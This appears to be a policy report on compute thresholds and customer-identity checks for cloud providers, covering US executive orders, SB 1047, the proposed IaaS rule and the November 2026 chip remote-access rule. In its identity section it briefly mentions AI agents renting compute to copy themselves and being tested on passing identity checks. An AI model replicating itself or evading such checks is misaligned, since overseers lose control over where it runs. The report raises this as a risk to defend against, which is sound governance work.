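| Total FLOP of a training run | Developer exactly; compute provider roughly, from chip-hours | At signing if the contract fixes the amount, otherwise during the run | The provider may not know how hard the chips are working |
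| Size of the cluster | Data-centre operator and, in part, the chip seller | Before any job starts | A huge cluster may serve many small customers |
| Chips rented at one time | Compute provider | When the customer orders | A small cluster can complete a large run slowly |
| Money spent | Compute provider and customer | At signing or on each invoice | Prices change, and in-house use has no invoice |
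| Type of customer | Compute provider, after verifying identity and ownership | At sign-up | The customer may lie |
| Model capability | Developer and outside testers | During or after training | The provider cannot see it, and the model already exists |

A threshold based on a model's capability would be closest to the harm that lawmakers want to prevent, but nobody can test capability until the model is trained. Egan and Heim instead chose total FLOP because more computation typically produces a more capable model, and providers can calculate the total from the chip-hours they bill.

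That calculation depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on H100 chips takes about 94 million chip-hours at 30 percent utilisation and 56 million at 50 percent. A law should specify which utilisation figure providers must assume. If they assumed 100 percent, they would start the check after at most 28 million chip-hours. This would never be too late, but they would check some customers whose runs were well below the threshold.

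Many customers state in the contract how much compute they want, so the provider can check them before they start. Others buy more as they go, and Egan and Heim want providers to watch for them and begin the check before they reach the threshold. If the threshold were 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, Fenwright, the hypothetical start-up, would reach it in about 29 days with its 10,000 H100s. If the provider began the check at 80 percent of the threshold, it would have six days to finish. An 80-hour check would take one analyst two working weeks, so the provider would need to begin at about half the threshold or assign more staff.

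A threshold based on the number of chips rented at one time is easier to enforce because the provider knows that number before the rental starts. But a customer with 750 H100s, a modest cluster, could reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 13 months. A good rule would therefore count both the chips in use and the total compute used over a year or more.

Some rules depend on the type of customer instead of size, or on both. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify every foreign customer, however little they rented. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fenwright would not face those duties until its revenue passed that amount, even if it trained one of the world's most capable models.

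### The thresholds that governments and researchers have written down

In 2023 Egan and Heim suggested starting the threshold at the amount of compute used to train models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Only a handful of models had used that much compute at the time. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of $50 million for GPT-4's training, and argued that a company able to spend that much could also afford the cost of a check.

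President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a higher threshold. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster whose machines were in one data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could together perform a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers whose training runs exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations on such a cluster. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

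SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough compute to train a covered model. The bill covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for cloud compute. It also covered modified versions of those models if the modification took at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

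The US rule of November 2026, which requires a licence to supply certain foreign data centres with advanced chips, sets its threshold in a different unit, at 12 million aggregate total processing performance (TPP). According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS adds up the access that all companies with headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country receive at one data centre, or at several that work as one. A data centre can therefore exceed the threshold without any large customers, for example if eight Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s.

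An older US test, which still applies, uses the customer's share of a data centre's compute. WilmerHale explains that chip sellers already needed a licence if a covered company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 percent of the total. The result depends heavily on the size of the data centre. A Chinese company renting 600 of 1,000 chips would meet this test, while one renting 40,000 of 100,000 would not, though the new threshold covers it.

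### Converting TPP into chips, FLOP and dollars

TPP measures a chip's speed. It is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation (the number of binary digits used for each number). If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US trade regulations.

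Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It does 8-bit operations about twice as fast, which gives almost the same TPP, so a customer cannot reduce their TPP by training with 8-bit numbers. The executive order's 10<sup>26</sup> threshold counted every operation equally, so a developer who used 8-bit numbers could reach it in half the time.

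At 40 percent utilisation, the threshold in the 2026 rule converts as follows:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s
- 760 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP a second
- 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 30 days
- 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (3 × 10<sup>17</sup>) ≈ 330 million seconds, or more than ten years

A cluster at the 2026 threshold would thus need more than ten years to reach the 2023 threshold for a training run.

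The faster the chips, the fewer it takes to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200 does about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000 (2,250 × 16), so about 330 of them reach 12 million. The newer chips in Nvidia's GB300 systems do up to 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives them a TPP of 60,000 (15,000 × 4), so 200 of them reach the threshold. But those 200 chips do only about two-thirds as many 16-bit operations a second as the 760 H100s it takes to reach the threshold, because Nvidia improved 4-bit speed much more than 16-bit speed. The threshold is therefore stricter on the newest chips for a developer who trains with 16-bit numbers.

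Renting 760 H100s for 30 days uses about 547,000 chip-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two hourly prices for mid-October 2026, a transaction-based index of $2.74 and a preliminary median of $3.53 in advertisements. The month would cost $1.5 million at the first price and $1.9 million at the second. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, so renting 330 B200s for 30 days would cost about $2.3 million. The comparison with the H100 is rough because the B200 price is "implied".

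These prices show why money is a poor measure on its own. A limit of $2 million a month would cover the customer with B200s but not the one with H100s at $2.74 an hour, although both rent the same TPP. Prices also change, and rental rates for several Nvidia chips rose sharply in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. If rents doubled, a fixed spending limit would apply to customers using half as many chip-hours. Falling rents would have caused the opposite problem for SB 1047. A 10<sup>26</sup> run on H100s costs about $190 million at $2.74 an hour, but below about $1.42 an hour it would cost less than $100 million and fall outside the bill.

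The table below converts each threshold into a number of H100s. For training-run thresholds, this is the number that would reach the threshold in 30 days at 40 percent utilisation. For TPP and cluster thresholds, it is the number whose combined peak speed equals the threshold.

| Threshold | As written | H100s | Rent for 30 days at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, biological data (2023) | 10<sup>23</sup> operations | 100 | $0.2 million |
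| US remote-access rule (November 2026) | 12 million TPP | 760 | $1.5 million |
| US Diffusion Rule, low-volume orders (January 2025) | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 | $3.4 million |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 9,800 | $19 million |
| Egan and Heim (2023) | GPT-4's scale, about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 20,000 | $38 million |
| Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047, training run | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 98,000 | $190 million |
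| Executive Order 14110, cluster | 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second | 100,000 | $200 million |

### Why the 2026 threshold is so low

The 2026 threshold covers customers about 130 times smaller than those who could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a month. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed low-volume orders of more than twice that size without a licence.

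The two thresholds serve different purposes. The 2023 order was meant to identify models larger than any that developers had publicly released, whoever trained them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to stop companies from particular countries from getting around controls on chip exports. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the target as computing power that can train or run advanced models, and lists military and intelligence uses among the dangers. A company can use an existing model for espionage without training a new one.

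ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* supports this reading. Its estimate of the compute useful for frontier training counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, well above the threshold of about 760 H100s. The paper also describes the threshold as low enough to cover large deployments of finished models. Such a deployment may be harmless for frontier safety, but it still gives a barred company the computing power that export controls are meant to deny it.

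A lawmaker should not copy a threshold from an export rule into a safety law, or the reverse. Under an export rule set at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a barred company could rent 90,000 H100s for a month without being checked. A safety law set at 12 million TPP (total processing performance) would cover many companies that only run ordinary chatbots.

### Checking too many customers, or too few

A provider that rented out a million H100s in blocks of 760 would have about 1,300 customers at the 2026 threshold. Checking each one for 80 hours would take about 105,000 hours, or more than 50 full-time staff for a year. The same million chips could supply at most ten customers with enough to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a month. For a law meant to cover only runs of that size, about 99 percent of the checks would be unnecessary.

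The 2026 rule avoids much of this work by combining size with type of customer. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects only about a hundred more licence applications a year. But a data centre operator must find out where its customers' headquarters and ultimate parents are before it knows which customers are covered, so the number of customers who must answer questions will be much larger than the number of licences.

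A high threshold saves work but misses dangerous projects that need little compute. A developer training a model on biological sequences could reach 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a month with about 100 H100s, for less than $200,000. That cluster has 1.6 million TPP, about an eighth of the 2026 threshold, and the run uses a thousandth of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Running a stolen model can take even fewer chips. A two-terabyte model could fit in the memory of about 32 H100s, with some room for processing users' requests.

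If the million-chip provider lowered its threshold to 100 chips, it could have to check as many as 10,000 customers. At 80 hours each, that would take about 400 full-time staff. The executive order dealt with this problem by setting a lower threshold only for biological data. That works if the developer reports its own training, but a compute provider would have to trust the customer's description of the data.

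The provider could save staff time by setting several thresholds with different checks. It could spend one hour confirming the identity and ultimate parent of anyone renting at least 100 H100s, and 80 hours on anyone renting at least 10,000. If it had a million chips, this would take at most 18,000 hours, or about a year's work for nine full-time staff. The short check would probably not reveal a dangerous biological project, but it would expose some false identities and give investigators a name if they later had reason to look.

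The Diffusion Rule took a version of this approach by requiring chip sellers, for certain sales, to get the buyer's promise not to transfer the chips or rent out access to them beyond a group of allied countries. According to Hogan Lovells, the seller had to send that promise to BIS before the first shipment if the chips totaled more than 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

### Revising the threshold

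A fixed compute threshold soon covers a different set of customers. Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that the compute used for training was doubling every six to 12 months. At that rate, a developer whose largest run was an eighth of the threshold would reach it in 18 months to three years. Egan and Heim want the government to review the threshold regularly with industry. It might need to fall as training becomes more efficient, or rise if society gets better at managing the risks.

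Each law determines who can change its threshold. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, and the order's own numbers applied only until the department did so. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed raising the network speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, but President Trump revoked the order before the bureau had finalized the change. Under SB 1047, a state agency could have changed the 10<sup>26</sup> figure starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum, apart from adjustments for inflation. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

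BIS can act fastest. Its November 2026 interim final rule took effect the day it was published, without a vote in Congress. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also removed the licence exception for low-volume orders. BIS accepts comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on both the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres. According to WilmerHale, BIS can also tell individual companies that they need a licence for particular buyers, so it can act on a specific concern without changing the threshold for everyone.

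Quick changes to the threshold make it harder for companies to plan, since a data centre takes years to build and its customers may sign long contracts. A sensible compromise is for the legislature to state the purpose of the threshold and let an agency review the number every year. The agency should normally give several months' notice of a change, and act immediately only when it can identify an urgent danger. It should also expect some customers to split their work to stay below any published number.

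To judge whether the threshold is too high, the agency could ask providers to check a random sample of customers below it. If 60 checks found no dangerous project, the agency could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of these smaller customers had one. But if there were 10,000 smaller customers, there could still be several hundred dangerous projects among them, so the agency would also need to investigate warning signs, such as a false address or a laboratory's refusal to explain its work.

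## Checking a compute customer, from sign-up to report

A threshold determines which customers a compute provider must check. Two American proposals describe in detail what the provider should then do. In 2023 Egan and Heim adapted the duties of banks into a list for providers whose customers rent enough compute to train a frontier model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's draft regulation *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) covered the foreign customers of American IaaS providers.

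Heim and colleagues describe four roles for a provider. As a securer, it protects models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it logs who used how much compute. As a verifier, it confirms who customers are and what they are doing, and as an enforcer, it limits or cuts off those who break the rules. The draft regulation mostly concerned keeping records on foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the records to American customers at frontier scale and to add the roles of verifier and enforcer.

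### The proposed IaaS rule and its legal basis

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. It targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators can trace them. The order required the Commerce Department to make providers verify their foreign customers' identities. The department asked for comments that September and received 21.

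President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required the department to make providers report foreign training runs and extend the identity checks to their foreign resellers. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Export law offered a weaker basis because, according to WilmerHale, BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity ships nothing to the user.

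The department took comments on its proposed rule until 29 April 2024. When Trump revoked the 2023 order, he removed the instruction on which the training reports and reseller duties were based. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the department could still finalize the identity-check requirements, but it appears not to have issued a final rule by December 2026. The draft is still useful because, unlike most proposals, it specifies forms, deadlines and penalties.

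### Identity

Commenters told the department in 2021 that providers had no common practice for sign-up, though most asked for an email address and a means of payment. The proposed rule would have required providers to collect at least each foreign customer's name, address, phone number, email address, payment details and the places from which they would use the service. Providers would also have had to log the IP address, date and time of each access.

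Egan and Heim ask for more about the company, including proof of incorporation, a tax number, its articles of association, and the names of its directors and senior managers. For owners and key staff, they want the date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number. The Bureau of Industry and Security left out national ID numbers because it considered verifying them unduly burdensome and unnecessary. That makes sense for someone who rents one server for $20 a month, but the cost of verification is trivial for a customer about to spend $20 million. The number also helps distinguish people with the same name.

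The provider can verify these details with documents or by other means, such as searching a company register. Documents are easy to collect but easy to forge, while a register entry is harder to fake but may be out of date. The proposed rule allowed either method, or both, if the provider could form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. For a large order, the provider should use both and get the entry directly from the register instead of accepting the customer's copy.

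A provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking everyone. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected in a summary of its comments, *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, that Americans would have to produce documents or other information to prove their status. Egan and Heim's approach avoids this for most people because it checks only large customers, whatever their nationality. They also suggest combining the two approaches, with a light check for every account and a full one above the threshold.

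Egan and Heim want providers to confirm that each account belongs to a legitimate legal entity, partly so that an AI system cannot rent compute to copy itself. The UK AI Security Institute has tested whether AI agents can pass the identity checks involved in renting compute.

### Ownership

Under the proposed rule, a beneficial owner was anyone who met the 25 percent ownership test that banks use or who exercised "substantial control" over the company. The provider would have collected the same details about each owner as about the customer. An American account would have come under the rule as soon as a foreigner became a beneficial owner or the customer resold part of the account to a foreigner.

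Suppose a company in Shenzhen with thousands of small shareholders sets up a subsidiary in Delaware and hires an American to run it. The subsidiary counts as a US person because it is organised under American law, and no individual owns 25 percent. The rule would apply only if someone in Shenzhen had substantial control, and the department was still asking for comments on what counted as substantial control. A provider can avoid the problem by also asking who the ultimate parent is and where it is headquartered. Egan and Heim's list also includes board members and the source of the company's money, which would give the provider further clues.

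A customer's ownership can change after sign-up. The proposed rule would have required customers to report new beneficial owners and providers to recheck the information periodically. A provider of frontier-scale compute should also repeat the check whenever a customer raises money or greatly increases its order.

### Stated purpose

Egan and Heim propose requiring customers to state a purpose. The proposed rule would not have required this, but it would have required providers to explain to the department how they detected large training runs.

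"AI research" is too vague an answer to check against later usage, so the provider should ask how many chips the customer will use and when, whether it will train a model or run one, how large its biggest single training run will be, and who else will have access. The provider can compare each answer with the order, the invoices or the access logs. It does not need to know the model's design or training data.

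Several large providers also develop AI models, so a customer's answers to a check for dangerous projects could reveal its plans to a competitor. This gives customers a good reason to say as little as possible. Providers should keep the answers with their compliance staff and bar their model developers from seeing them.

### Resellers and sublessors

A provider that sells to a reseller can approve the reseller's procedures, demand the names of the reseller's customers, or insist on a direct contract with each large user.

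The proposed rule relied on approving procedures. American resellers would have had the same duties as other providers, but could have adopted the original provider's programme by agreement. A provider could have sold through a foreign reseller only if the reseller had a written programme that met the same standards. If evidence showed that the reseller was not following its programme, the provider would have had to act, and to end the relationship within 30 days if the reseller did not fix the problem. The rule did not count foreign subsidiaries of American providers as American providers, after commenters argued that including them would exceed the 2021 order.

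This approach protects the reseller's customer list, which is often its main asset, but the provider might learn of a dangerous customer only after something has gone wrong. Egan and Heim would have the provider investigate sublessors where relevant. The provider could apply this by size. For example, a reseller could withhold the names of customers who rent fewer than 100 chips and disclose the rest, while anyone renting 10,000 would sign directly with the provider.

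Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centres may now need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to the information. Contracts need to include that right from the start.

### Risk rating

The factors that Egan and Heim suggest for the government's high-risk profile vary greatly in strength:

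- The customer is on a US sanctions list or the Entity List, which names organizations that need a licence to receive certain American goods.
- The owners, board or managers have strong links to a country of concern, or the customer's network traffic does.
- The customer cannot explain where its money comes from.
- The customer is from a country that FATF calls high-risk.
- The customer wants far more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models.

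A match with a sanctions list can justify refusing a customer once the provider has confirmed that the customer is the person listed. Links to a country are much weaker evidence. Egan and Heim's examples include a manager's current affiliation with a research institution in a country of concern, which would cover many ordinary academics. Large data transfers to such a country might be backups. Providers should ask about these links, but refusing customers because of them alone would repeat the banks' habit of dropping whole groups. An unusually large order shows that a project is important, but not that anything is wrong with it.

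The proposed rule's red flags came from cybersecurity. They included suspicious identity documents, odd account activity, and warnings from victims or the police. The department asked which red flags should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model, but it did not propose any.

### What the provider can see

Once the customer starts work, the provider can compare usage with the stated purpose without reading code or data. It knows what the customer ordered and how long each chip was in use, and it can measure power and network traffic from outside the customer's software.

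| Signal | Typical of training | Typical of running a model | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Thousands of chips on one fast network | Many smaller groups, often in several regions | Very large models need many linked chips even to run |
| Chip-hours | Steady use for weeks, then a sharp fall | Use rises and falls with users' days and weeks | Overnight batch work can look steady |
| Network traffic | Heavy between chips, light to the outside | Constant requests and replies to the outside | Some training includes running the model |
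| Power | Repeated swings in which all the chips move together | Slower changes that follow demand | Equipment that smooths the swings |
| Storage | Large files at regular intervals, as the customer saves its progress | Weights loaded at the start, few large files written | The customer may save files elsewhere |

The power signal arises because thousands of chips compute at the same time during training and then pause to exchange results, which takes less power. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Esha Choukse and colleagues, 2025) describes these swings as a danger to the electricity grid and proposes ways to smooth them, such as batteries and software that keeps chips busy during the pauses. If data centres adopt these measures, power readings taken outside the smoothing equipment will reveal less about training.

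Newer training methods also make training harder to distinguish from serving users. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and developers adjust it according to how good those answers are, so part of the cluster behaves as if it were serving users. A provider that looks at only one signal could easily mistake such a run for ordinary use.

Some error is tolerable if a flag only leads the provider to question the customer. Suppose a provider has 200 large customers, 20 of whom are training frontier models, and its software classifies 95 percent of each group correctly. It would wrongly flag nine of the other 180 and miss one of the 20. An analyst could speak to all nine in a week. The same error rate would be unacceptable if the software automatically cut off the customers it flagged.

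Total compute is easier to measure but can also mislead. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use may be two to four times what the final training run needs, because the developer also runs experiments. If the invoices add up to 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the largest run may have used only 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>. The provider therefore knows only the upper limit on the largest run's size and must ask the customer for the actual figure. For customers whose needs are unclear at the start, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. They expect few close cases, because most customers will use either far less than the threshold or far more.

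### Confidential computing

Usage records do not reveal a customer's training data or safety tests, but confidential computing might let the customer prove one fact about its work while keeping the rest secret. The chip encrypts a job's memory so that the provider cannot read it, and produces a signed statement, called an attestation, about the software it is running.

Researchers have built small versions. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues ran safety benchmarks on an open-weight Llama model inside such a protected environment, so the auditor did not need to see the model and the developer did not need to see the test questions. Running a benchmark this way is much easier than proving what happened during a month of training on 10,000 chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a review of the wider field by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, found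 that many of the necessary technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested.

The protection is also vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory. It extracted secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD processors and undermined the confidential mode of Nvidia's AI chips. Remote customers couldn't use this attack to deceive their provider because they can't attach anything to the server. But a developer that runs its own data centre could use such an attack to forge evidence for a regulator.

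### Refusing or limiting a customer

The proposed rule would have made each provider write down when it would refuse an account, what a customer could do while checks continued, and when it would close an account it could not verify. Providers would also have needed a remedy for honest customers who failed the check. The draft required providers to verify customers before opening an account, but the department asked whether it should allow earlier access.

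Limited early access is reasonable if the limit is low. A new customer with 50 H100s for two weeks could perform about 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, roughly 1/400 of 10<sup>25</sup>. Egan and Heim propose cutting off customers who reach the threshold before completing the check.

Customers may also refuse to answer questions. Under the export rule of November 2026, if a data-centre customer withholds information about its own customers, the chip seller is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that being unable to provide enough information is also a warning sign. A compute provider could adopt the same policy for large orders, but allow time for customers waiting for a document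 from a slow registry.

The proposed rule also let the Secretary of Commerce ban or restrict accounts for a foreign person, or for a whole country, linked to cyberattacks. The rule's introduction said such a decision would take effect after 30 days, but the draft text gave providers 180 days to comply, enough time for six training runs of a month each. Egan and Heim would let the regulator tell a provider to pause or stop a customer's compute, which is useful only if it works within hours.

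### Reports and records

The proposed rule would have required a report whenever a provider knew that a foreign customer's deal could result in the training of a covered model. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by choosing not to learn the facts. The report would cover the customer's identity and payments, the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also describe any serious security breach in the past four years and how the customer protected its model weights.

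The duty extended to deals that did not look like rentals. In one of the department's examples, an American company invested in a foreign one and paid partly in cloud credits. In another, a small training project grew until the model met the technical conditions. The department had not yet published those conditions, and CDT called the definition vague and broad enough to include many models.

| Duty under the proposed rule | Deadline |
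|---|---|
| Report a covered training deal | 15 days |
| Report a deal made through a foreign reseller | 15 days for the reseller to tell the provider; 30 days in total to reach the department |
| Answer a follow-up question or correct an error | 15 days |
| Hand over a written identity programme on request | 10 days |
| Certify the programme | Every year |
| Keep customer records | Two years after the account closes or was last used |

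A customer with 98,000 H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 30 days, so a report made through a reseller might arrive on the last day of the run. Reports on direct customers would come sooner, especially if the provider counted the deadline from when the customer signed the contract. A better rule would require the report before the run starts.

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would check every customer above the threshold but report only those who matched the high-risk profile, so the government would learn about fewer customers. This protects ordinary developers' privacy. But a regulator that receives only suspicious cases cannot tell how many frontier models are in training. To fill that gap, providers could send a short notice of every large run and the full customer file only in high-risk cases.

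Providers that keep customer records have to balance investigators' needs against the risk of a leak. A two-year retention period is short compared with the five years that banks keep records, and harm from a model may appear late. But CDT considered the period lengthy and the amount of data excessive, and warned of conflict with European privacy law. A provider could keep the customer's name, owners, stated purpose and chip-hours for five years, and delete passport copies and detailed access logs much earlier. Egan and Heim would also keep records of refusals, which can help a provider recognize a customer who returns under another name.

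### Who receives the reports, and who may share them

Under the proposed rule, reports would have gone to the Commerce Department. Its Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, which joined the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2022, was in charge. Egan and Heim instead propose a new Commerce unit for AI regulation that would draw on BIS, FinCEN's experience with banks, and outside researchers. They worry that providers will know far more than the regulator and may come to dominate it. A unit with its own engineers could carry out spot checks.

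Providers also need to warn each other, since a customer could rent 2,000 chips from each of five clouds. Egan and Heim want antitrust guidance on this kind of sharing. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said that well-designed sharing of threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Egan and Heim also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing any others. It would find a company that used the same tax number at all five clouds, but would miss five companies with different tax numbers and the same hidden owner.

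The law may also forbid the report. CDT argued that the Stored Communications Act prohibits providers from giving the government customer details such as phone and credit card numbers without a subpoena or other legal process. An agency's regulation cannot override an act of Congress, so a provider could be penalised for not reporting and sued for reporting. A statute protects banks when they report suspicious activity, but the proposed rule contained no similar protection for providers. Congress should authorise the disclosure and protect providers that report in good faith, but leave them liable for reports they know to be false.

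The maximum civil penalty under the proposal was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, so it would have been $380 million for a training run that cost $190 million in rent. A deliberate violation could have brought a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. But Egan and Heim's account of banking shows that penalties work only if someone imposes them. Regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Egan and Heim also suggest paying whistleblowers, since employees may be the first to know that a provider is ignoring its duties.

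### Certification, exemptions and cost

Each year, providers would have told the department how they verified customers and detected training runs, how many customers they had, which foreign resellers they used, and how many foreign accounts they had failed to verify. The last figure is the most useful, because it shows whether the written programme works. The department could also have inspected programmes and requested audits.

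A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity programme if it had a strong system for detecting and stopping abuse. The department would also consider whether the provider cooperated with the police and shared threat analysis with other providers. In 2021 some commenters had opposed any exemptions, while others hoped that good security practice would spare them the cost of the checks. Monitoring customers' behaviour may work well against hackers, who leave known traces, but it is a poor substitute for identity checks on AI developers, because dangerous training looks much like any other training. The draft sensibly still required exempt providers to report training runs.

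The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated the cost to industry at between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. The low figure assumes 25 affected providers. The high one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which probably do not sell cloud computing. The bureau expected each firm to open between 100 and 1,000 foreign accounts a year, and each account to take 20 minutes and cost $39 to check. A large cloud provider that opened a million such accounts would spend $39 million on these checks alone, so the total could exceed the high estimate. Twenty minutes is enough for a basic identity check but far too little to examine a company about to train a frontier model.

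The department estimated that reviewing 500 notifications would cost it $409,200. But its stated assumptions, that two officials would each spend ten hours on a notification at $102.30 an hour, give a total of about $1.02 million. Either figure would pay for only a handful of staff to oversee the whole industry. The department could not put a value on the benefits because it lacked data on attacks. Some commenters doubted that there would be many benefits, since skilled attackers could avoid the checks, and others feared that customers would move to foreign clouds.

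### A customer that asks for ten times the chips

Fenwright, the hypothetical start-up, rents 500 H100s for 90 days to adapt an open-weight model for lawyers. The job would use about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 40 percent utilisation and cost $3 million at $2.74 per chip-hour. The provider's threshold for a full check is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so Fenwright gets only a basic one. After 30 days, it asks for 5,000 chips for the remaining 60 days.

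The new total would be about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the bill about $21 million. Fenwright would receive the 50 percent warning 26 days after the increase and cross the threshold after about 55 days. The provider does not need to wait for either, because the request is already larger than the project Fenwright described.

An analyst asks what has changed, who will pay and who will use the chips. Fenwright replies that it has signed several law firms and needs the chips to serve them. But it has ordered all 5,000 on a single fast network, which a service for lawyers would not normally need. When the analyst points this out, Fenwright says it now also plans to train its own model, with money from a foreign investment fund that has just bought 28 percent of the company.

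This could be innocent, since start-ups often change their plans and forget to tell suppliers. The provider lets Fenwright have 1,000 chips for two weeks, which adds only about 5 percent of the threshold, and does the full check in that time. It asks for the investment agreement, the names of the people who control the fund, and a new statement of purpose that gives the size of the planned run.

If the documents match public registers and the fund has no barred owners, the provider supplies the 5,000 chips and reviews usage at both warning levels. If Fenwright will not say who controls the fund, the provider refuses the larger order, keeps the correspondence and reports the case, because unclear funding is part of Egan and Heim's high-risk profile.

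Under the proposed rule, Fenwright's account could have been subject to the identity checks if a foreign individual controlled the fund. The provider would also have had 15 days to report the training run if the model met the department's technical conditions. If Fenwright and its new investor were both American-owned, the rule would not have applied, even for the same model trained on the same chips.

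## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

The Commerce Department appears never to have finalized the customer checks it proposed for American cloud providers in 2024. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since reached some of the same customers by regulating chip sales. Since 19 November 2026, a company has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad that rents too much computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. A seller must find out who rents the chips to tell whether it needs a licence, so this export control also works as a KYC rule.

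Before the rule, Chinese companies were renting access abroad to advanced AI chips they could not buy. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips after the United States tightened its controls on China in the early 2020s, and data centres in the region supplied computing power to Chinese customers. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using such arrangements to circumvent existing restrictions. It also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that government departments disagreed about issuing it.

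### When a supplier needs a licence

The central provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. It applies to anyone who knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP), or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A covered company has its headquarters or its ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of arms-embargoed countries. The provision also covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology. BIS reviews each licence application individually, and no licence exceptions apply.

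US export rules can apply to a chip made in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia because BIS claims jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. According to National Law Review, BIS keeps that jurisdiction after another company builds the chip into a server. The rules usually do not apply to a foreign product if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of its value, but a supplier that knows of a prohibited use cannot rely on that allowance here.

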